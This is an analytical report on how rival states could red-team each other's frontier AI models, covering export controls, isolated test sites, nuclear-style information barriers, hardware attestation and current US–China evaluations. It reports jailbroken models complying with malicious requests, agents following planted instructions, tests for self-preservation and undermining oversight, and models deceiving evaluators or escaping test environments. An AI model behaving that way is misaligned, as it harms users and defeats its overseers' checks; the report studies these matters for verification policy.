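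The host and the rival could agree in writing that an approved test is not assistance. But they also owe their treaty duties to all the other members, so they would be safer if those members accepted this interpretation.

Testers also have to obey their own country's secrecy laws. Their government can authorise them to type particular facts into a foreign computer, but it would have to choose those facts beforehand. A tester who has a good idea during the test may have to ask for permission before trying it.

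**The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the department eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June.

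The law firm Greenberg Traurig's report *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, so holding a test there would not have avoided it.

The department told one company in a confidential letter that it needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad. The letter's legal basis is uncertain. The case for control is clearest for weights, because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a "release" of the model.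 The department might reply that distillation lets users reconstruct the model's abilities from its answers. But its rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that dangerous answers could be controlled technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory would be a particular problem for a rival red team, because the purpose of the test is to produce such information. The June letter did not rely on this theory. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of controlled US technology.

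A government that agreed to a test could presumably license it, so these uncertainties need not prevent one. The greater danger is that the government changes its mind partway through. Anthropic removed access within hours of receiving the June letter. A host government could use the same power to end a test just before the team succeeded, so the rules should say that a suspended test is unfinished and does not support any claim.

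The June dispute began with a jailbreak report from a tester, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If a report from a business partner can take a model off the market for more than two weeks, a developer will fear one from a rival state even more.

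Holding the test in a third country would cause other problems. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned recipients, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The host would also have to send its weights abroad, which is the loss it fears most.

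### An isolated building on the host's soil

The simplest physical protection is a guarded building with no outside network connection. The host installs the model there, and the testers leave their phones and storage devices at the door. Under this form of managed access, the testers work at terminals that carry only text and commands, including commands to train the model further, and never touch the machines that hold the weights.

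The building would protect large secrets much better than small ones. In the table, the host lets the team take out one megabyte of text a day, about the length of a 500-page book. The sizes are illustrative.

| What leaves | Size | Time at one megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 2,700 years |
| Two billion tokens of answers for distillation | 8 gigabytes | About 22 years |
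| A ten-page weapons protocol | 30 kilobytes | Under an hour |
| A jailbreak prompt | 1 kilobyte | About 90 seconds |

Nobody could steal the weights through such a narrow channel, but a storage card the size of a fingernail could hold them, so guards would still have to search people. The limit would also prevent distillation on the scale that the US agencies describe. It would not stop a tester from memorising a short protocol or prompt.

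A host might also want to limit the number of queries. Nine testers who each asked 200 questions a day for 40 days would ask 72,000, less than 0.5% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Chinese laboratories. But that is not far below the 100,000 queries in the attack on Gemini, so a limit at this level might still allow someone to copy a narrow ability. The number of queries would also be a poor measure of long agent runs, since a single request can produce a huge amount of text. A thousand runs of two million tokens each would produce two billion tokens.

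The host would therefore do better to limit what the testers can take out of the building than how many questions they ask. If they can't take the answers with them, extra queries do little to help them distill the model, and a low query limit would mainly reduce their chance of finding uplift.

The rival also has reason to distrust a building that the host controls. The host could film the screens, record the keystrokes and put microphones in the room where the team plans its next questions. The team could bring a tent or a small cabin for private discussions and check it for bugs, but the host could still record the questions the team enters into the model.

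### Reading what the testers see

Host officials could review the team's notes as the testers leave, or read each of the model's answers before the testers see it. Reviewing the notes lets officials remove incidental secrets, such as details of how the developer trained the model, without interfering with the search for weapons uplift. Reading the answers first protects the host more, but it also lets the host hide evidence that would disprove its claim.

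The loss of evidence could be large. Suppose that without review the team would have a 75% chance of finding uplift if it exists, and that reviewers withhold 30% of the answers that would have shown it. The team's chance of finding uplift falls to about 53%. If the team would report any uplift it found but reports none, a third state that began with a 20% belief in uplift should lower it to 11%, compared with 6% had there been no review. Even honest reviewers could cause this loss, because a careful official would want to remove answers that reveal a sensitive ability.

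Reviewers also see the questions, and testers who know this may withhold their best ones. If that cut the detection probability to 40%, silence would lower the third state's belief only to 13%, even if the reviewers removed nothing.

A neutral reviewer would ease both problems, but that person would learn the host's and the rival's secrets, giving both intelligence services a reason to recruit them. Governments have looked for ways to have a machine do this job, and most of that work concerns nuclear warheads.

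### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

If two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, inspectors need to know that each object is a real warhead, because the host could hand over a fake and keep the real one. But a measurement detailed enough to prove this could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a device that makes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed.

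Britain and Norway began researching this together in 2007 under the UK–Norway Initiative. In a practice inspection in 2009 they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon, so no real design was at risk. They also built an information barrier. It recorded an object's gamma rays, checked whether they came from plutonium with the mix of isotopes expected in a weapon, and turned on a green or red light.

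The host and the inspectors both had to trust the device. If the host built it alone, it might show green for a fake, and if the inspectors did, it might secretly store the full measurement. No host would dismiss the risk of hidden storage after American agents hid eavesdropping equipment in the UN's monitoring system in Iraq. The British and Norwegian engineers therefore designed the device together and kept it simple enough for both sides to examine.

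Random choice can add protection. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the inspectors can pick one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one device, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will pick it for the measurement. Otherwise, they can find the tampering when they take it apart. The host keeps the device that measured the warhead, in case it has stored anything secret.

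Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. The method compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. The host knows the pattern neutrons make on a bank of detectors after passing through a real warhead. It secretly preloads two banks with the negative of that pattern, so that places where few neutrons will arrive start with high counts. The inspectors then choose at random which bank goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object, and a beam of neutrons passes through each.

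If the object is genuine, the neutrons fill in the negative and every detector ends with about the same count. The inspectors see a blank picture and learn only that the two objects match. If the object is a fake, the picture shows where it differs. The host could cheat by preloading one bank to suit the fake, but it would have to guess which bank the inspectors will use with it. The chance of guessing right is one in two for a single test and about 3% for five in a row.

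The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Members of the same group and their colleagues later demonstrated it on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, which is still far from a real warhead in a military building.

These methods work because a test can show that two objects match without revealing how they are built. Similarly, a check can confirm that two AI model files are the same without revealing their contents. Showing weapons uplift is much harder, because the evidence is usually the dangerous answer itself. A zero-knowledge test could therefore help a rival confirm that it is testing the declared model, but it offers no obvious way to measure how much the model helps with weapons development.

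### Proving which model is running

Commercial chips already offer a version of the sealed device that a test could use. It is called an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A feature called attestation lets someone outside check what is running in the enclave.

1. The host computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights and gives it to the rival.
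2. The host loads the encrypted weights into the enclave, where a program that both sides have examined computes the hash again.
3. The chip signs a statement of which program is running and what hash it found, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The rival checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the two hashes.
5. The testers encrypt their questions so that only the program in the enclave can read them.

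If everything works, the rival knows that the answers come from the declared file, and the host can't read the questions. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the host uses that file anywhere else, and the host might have declared a weakened copy. Inspectors face the same problem when choosing a reference warhead, and one solution is to pick it at random from deployed missiles. Similarly, a rival could pick a server that is answering real customers and take the hash there. This would not help with a model that only the host's military laboratories use.

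The enclave could also limit what the testers learn. They could send in a program that questions the model, marks the answers and reports only a pass or fail for each task, without showing the answers to the testers or the questions to the host. The results of 100 tasks would be 100 bits, about as much information as 12 letters of ordinary text, which is too little to convey a protocol.

This arrangement makes it harder to elicit the model's abilities, because people do that by reading an answer, noticing what went wrong and trying again. A program can do some of this, but the team could not watch it or tell whether a failure came from the model or from a mistake in the program. The arrangement therefore suits hacking tasks, which a computer can mark, better than biology tasks.

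OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a small trial of a similar arrangement. The trial used an enclave to keep the test questions from the model's owner and the model from the tester. The model was GPT-2, which is old and small, and the biology questions were public, so neither side had secrets at risk. The trial showed that the software can work, but it did not show that rivals would trust it.

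### Chips that both sides would trust

With attestation, the testers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. A Chinese team testing an American model would probably have to rely on chips from Nvidia, which must obey US law, and an American team testing a Chinese model might have to rely on chips from Huawei. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the signing keys could help its government fake an attestation.

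China has already objected to possible controls in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after US lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Free Times' unsigned article *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* presents the episode as a sign that China distrusts Western verification technology.

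American policy has since given China more reason for doubt. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, including provisions from the Chip Security Act, and that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. These measures are meant to stop smuggling, but a Chinese official may reasonably suspect that a chip able to transmit its location could also transmit other information.

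Even an honest manufacturer may not be able to protect an enclave from the person who has the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such attacks. In a test on the host's soil, the host would have that access unless the rival guarded the machine day and night.

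A building with no outside connection would help here, since a chip with a backdoor could not send data out during the test. The two sides could also run the same questions on American and Chinese chips. If the answers matched, a faked result would require both sets of chips to be rigged in the same way. But different chips round their calculations slightly differently, so a model might give slightly different answers on each even without tampering, and the two sides would have to agree in advance how much difference to allow.

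Using two kinds of chip makes it harder to fake the model's identity, but secrets could then leak through either one. If each chip had an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. The host would therefore have to keep or destroy both machines after the test. It would also be reluctant to put its weights on a rival's chip.

### What is ready to use

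Two governments could set up guarded buildings, text-only terminals and hashes within months, since all three use ordinary technology. Enclaves are commercially available, but the attacks of 2025 show that they are not yet secure against a state that has the machine in its own building.

More ambitious tools are further off. Free Times describes two companies' products. Lucid Computing wants to use enclaves to give outsiders a yes or no answer on whether a chip is running a particular model, while Amodo Design repeats parts of a data centre's work on another machine and compares the results. The article cites no independent test of either product and notes that neither can find a hidden data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely separate ways to check AI agreements, which combine security features in chips, monitoring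 devices attached to them and information from staff. It also warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious attacks.

For a first test, the rival could record the hash of the weights in an isolated building and use attestation as an additional check. The rival would have to accept that the host might read its questions, which may be tolerable for claims about biology but probably not for claims about nuclear weapons.

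## Cross-border tests of AI models and current US–China proposals

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a host and its rival no longer need to negotiate most of the protections for a test. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further, and nobody else sees the questions they ask. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their leading models, so the American and British governments can test them on their own computers. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can usually only send them queries, as any customer can.

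### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

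The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

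These results provide fairly little evidence about weapons uplift. The jailbreak figure measures safeguards, which matter less in a model with published weights because anyone can train the refusals away. The cyber scores measure capability, but they only rank the models, and a model far behind the leader can still help a criminal gang break into a hospital's network.

CAISI also had conflicting motives. Finding DeepSeek's models dangerous would help the US government warn people off them, but finding them incapable would help it sell American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". A third state should therefore be cautious about treating a low DeepSeek score on cyber attacks as reassurance, since the testers' superiors were happy with a low score. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have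 published a reply.

CAISI has since tested stronger models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall in tests in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber abilities. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did no elicitation tailored to them.

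The British figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller than the American one, as we would expect if CAISI favoured American models. But the two institutes measured different things, which could easily explain the gap.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the weights were due by 27 July, so the testers had presumably used the version that Moonshot runs on its own servers. According to The Decoder, one test measured how far a model could get in turning a flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels, but it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and set a new high for open-weight models.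 It helped with exploit development and offensive operations, and its safeguards blocked neither.

This is probably the closest any of these tests came to a public finding of cyber uplift in a rival's model. It still didn't refute a no-uplift claim, because Moonshot had not agreed to a threshold or a comparison group. Like the other two developers, Moonshot seems to have made no detailed public response.

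The tests are also no evidence that a Chinese developer would agree to be tested. Consent can signal confidence in a model only when the developer could have refused, and a developer that has published its weights can't stop anyone from testing the model. Publishing the weights is itself weak evidence of confidence, even though it exposes the model to every hostile tester. Developers also publish weights to win users, and one that has never claimed its model gives no uplift risks little embarrassment if a tester finds some.

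With published weights, however, testers know which model they have, can train it as much as they like, and don't reveal their weapons questions to the host. Brazil or Indonesia could also download GLM-5.2 and repeat the British tests, or at least those that use public tasks, instead of deciding whether to believe Britain. Rival testing by consent is therefore mainly needed for closed models.

### A Chinese test of American models

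In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of 18 models. The models included Chinese ones and others from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory needed no special consent because it could query the closed models and download the open ones.

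It examined seven risks: cyber attacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between models. For each risk it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable dangers. A model past the yellow line would need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and its development and deployment should stop if it passed the red line.

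No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. It said a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling and deeper tests.

A Chinese institute thus had an opportunity to accuse American models of giving weapons help but did not do so. This would be more reassuring if the testing had been more thorough. The laboratory could not train the closed models further or see inside them, and refusals by the American models could have hidden abilities that the questions were meant to measure. The study also applied its colour zones to models from both countries, so it looks more like a general survey than an attempt to disprove a rival's claim. The American developers don't appear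 to have responded publicly.

### Two companies that tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the tests through APIs, without receiving each other's weights. Each company also switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on the same day in August.

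Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. In simulated conversations, they often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons and terrorist attacks.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini in some tests. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to make models invent facts. OpenAI responded to the findings about its own models partly by pointing to GPT-5, which it released after the tests and described as more resistant to misuse.

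Anthropic's misuse tests showed that two OpenAI models would discuss biological weapons, but a model can comply with a request and still give a useless protocol. The exercise did not measure weapons uplift, meaning whether the answers would help anyone more than a search engine would.

The exercise is still encouraging as an example of consent between rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publish unflattering results about its models, and both also reported weaknesses in their own. Their cooperation on testing survived a dispute at the start of August, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service but told Wired that OpenAI could still use the model for safety evaluations.

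The two companies had less to fear from testing than two states would. Their models were already on sale, so the tests exposed few new secrets, and each company tested the other from the start. Both also wanted to look responsible, which may have softened what each wrote about the other. In the earlier model's terms, their secrecy cost was close to zero. When that cost is so low, even a host with something to hide might agree to testing, especially if the tests leave out the most damaging subject.

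### Agreeing on how to test

A working group on biological evaluations has more modest aims. NTI, an American non-profit, announced its launch in August 2026 and runs it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that also helped the Shanghai laboratory write its risk framework. The participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run such evaluations.

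The group will not test any model. Participants may discuss only lawfully published information, and may not exchange weights, passwords, exact prompts, jailbreaks or laboratory advice. NTI keeps the membership list private, and members may not reveal who said what. These rules avoid most of the dangers of a hostile test because they exclude its adversarial elements.

Its planned products could still prevent many disputes between a red team and its host. One product is a standard form for reporting an evaluation, with entries for the system tested, the procedure, the assumptions, the uncertainty and the decision the result is meant to inform. A host and a rival could use a similar form to record a no-uplift claim and the conditions for refuting it.

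Another is an exercise in which members apply the same published or hypothetical result to a decision about releasing a model. If they disagree, the organisers will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, fear different attackers or have different thresholds. A joint panel judging a real accusation would face the same question, so it would be better to learn beforehand if American and Chinese specialists have different thresholds. The members are not government negotiators, so their conclusions would not bind either state.

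American and Chinese scholars have also begun to write about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and ten colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, considers how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Rival red-teaming would presumably count as oversight, with something like attestation used to prove which model the team is testing.

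The paper does not commit either government, but its joint authorship is some evidence that scholars on both sides can discuss verification as a practical problem. Another sign of Chinese interest is Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article hosted by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Dong favours safety assessments based on repeatable third-party tests and argues that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

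### Inspectors inside AI companies

A much bolder proposal would send each country's inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow AI development. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, call this Whole-Lab Inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also have AI agents search the company's data for possible violations, but they could not run the company's systems themselves.

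Inspectors like these could settle some doubts that a red team can't. They might find an internal test result that the host had suppressed, or notice engineers preparing a weakened copy of a model for foreign visitors. They could also see how much effort the company had put into testing its own model. But inspectors who can only read records can't search for an ability that the company never looked for. A rival that wanted to test a no-uplift claim thoroughly would need both inspectors and a red team.

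Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined state can already steal most of the trade secrets a host would give away in a test, by bribing employees, hacking networks or planting spyware in equipment, and that knowledge flows freely between companies anyway. If they are right, the host loses only what inspectors would learn beyond what spies already get. In the earlier model, a clean host refused a test when its loss from exposed secrets was 12 and its benefit from being believed was 10. If the rival would have stolen 70% of those secrets anyway, the loss from consenting would fall to 3.6 and the host would accept. A host whose model gives uplift would still refuse if the detection probability were 0.5.

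The 70% figure is only an illustration, and officials would probably choose a much lower one. An invited inspector can ask an engineer to explain a file, unlike a thief, who gets only fragments and may be caught. The company's messages might also contain jailbreaks, test results on weapons, and customers' private data, all of which a government would hesitate to hand over.

To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would count the world's AI chips from manufacturers' production and sales records and compare the total with the chips at declared sites, using satellite pictures and electricity data as a further check. This might reveal a secret project to train a leading model. It would be much less useful against a military laboratory adapting a copy of an existing model for weapons work, because adapting a model takes far less computing than building one. Wei and colleagues, for example,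 substantially improved a hacking agent with the equivalent of eight hours on a single processor.

They compare the plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. But an inspector who reads a virology project's logs has to judge what the project is for, as the Western visitors had to at Obolensk.

Choussat and Khoja are probably right that the plan needs no new technology. They also acknowledge that it needs political will, and neither government has shown much.

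### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the American side complained about misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese side rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure". In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (TAG24) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Many no-uplift claims respond to a similar fear, so this aim could in time give both governments a reason to compare test results.

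At their next summit, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

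The incident channel would be used to report problems after they had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows, but that the talks could build some confidence.

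On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was his hope for the dialogue around the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Exchanging practices would not require either country to submit a model to the other.

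No such exchange appears in the public accounts of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention testing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the written statements after the talks omitted even the military understanding. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had specified what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

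The Chinese account was also general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites a report by the official news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. By late November, neither government had announced an agreement on testing. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

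As with a vague no-uplift claim, nobody can design a test for the military understanding until the two governments define its terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they have not yet decided what counts as a major military action or how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### What each side objects to

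Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly rejected rival red-teaming, presumably because neither has received a formal proposal for it. Their statements on related subjects suggest how they would respond to one.

Trump objects that the United States is ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying after the September summit that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress. The leading state in the earlier model had the same reason to refuse. Bessent has treated the lead as the reason for talking. He says in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that he doubts there would be discussions if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the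 guardrails and then spread them to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to write the tests that its own models would have to pass.

China complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and its foreign and commerce ministries objected again when the United States tightened its rules on access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China might therefore ask for relief from chip controls in return for testing. This concession would make China's consent less informative, as would any reward that doesn't depend on the model.

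A foreign red team would be asking for more access than either China or the United States now guarantees to its own independent evaluators. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Some services also need a security assessment before launch. But the rules give no outside evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. American law doesn't provide for such access either, although Anthropic's chief executive has proposed it.

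Chinese officials recognise some of the technical dangers a red team would face. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is guidance and creates no right to test anything, but the two governments could discuss how to detect such behaviour without revealing how capable their own models are.

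### From exchanging methods to hostile testing

The table runs from activities that only share information to a full rival test.

| Activity | Status in late November 2026 | Tests a particular model | Host can refuse | Rival state does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi dialogue | Talks under way, no testing agreement announced | No | – | – |
| NTI–Concordia working group | Launched | No | – | – |
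| Safe AI Forum paper | Published research | No | – | – |
| Shanghai laboratory's survey | Done | Yes | Only by blocking accounts, for closed models | Partly, through a state-backed institute |
| CAISI tests of Chinese models | Done several times | Yes | No, once the weights are public | Yes |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Done once, without measuring uplift | Yes | Yes | No, the rivals are companies |
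| Whole-Lab Inspection | Proposal | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Rival red team testing a no-uplift claim | No known case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order in the middle is debatable. UK AISI's tests belong near CAISI's, although Britain is less directly China's rival in AI. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic come closer than CAISI's to having a host that could have refused the test, but their testers were less like a hostile government. Whole-Lab Inspection proposes inspectors from a rival state, working with consent, but they would read about the model instead of trying to get weapons help from it.
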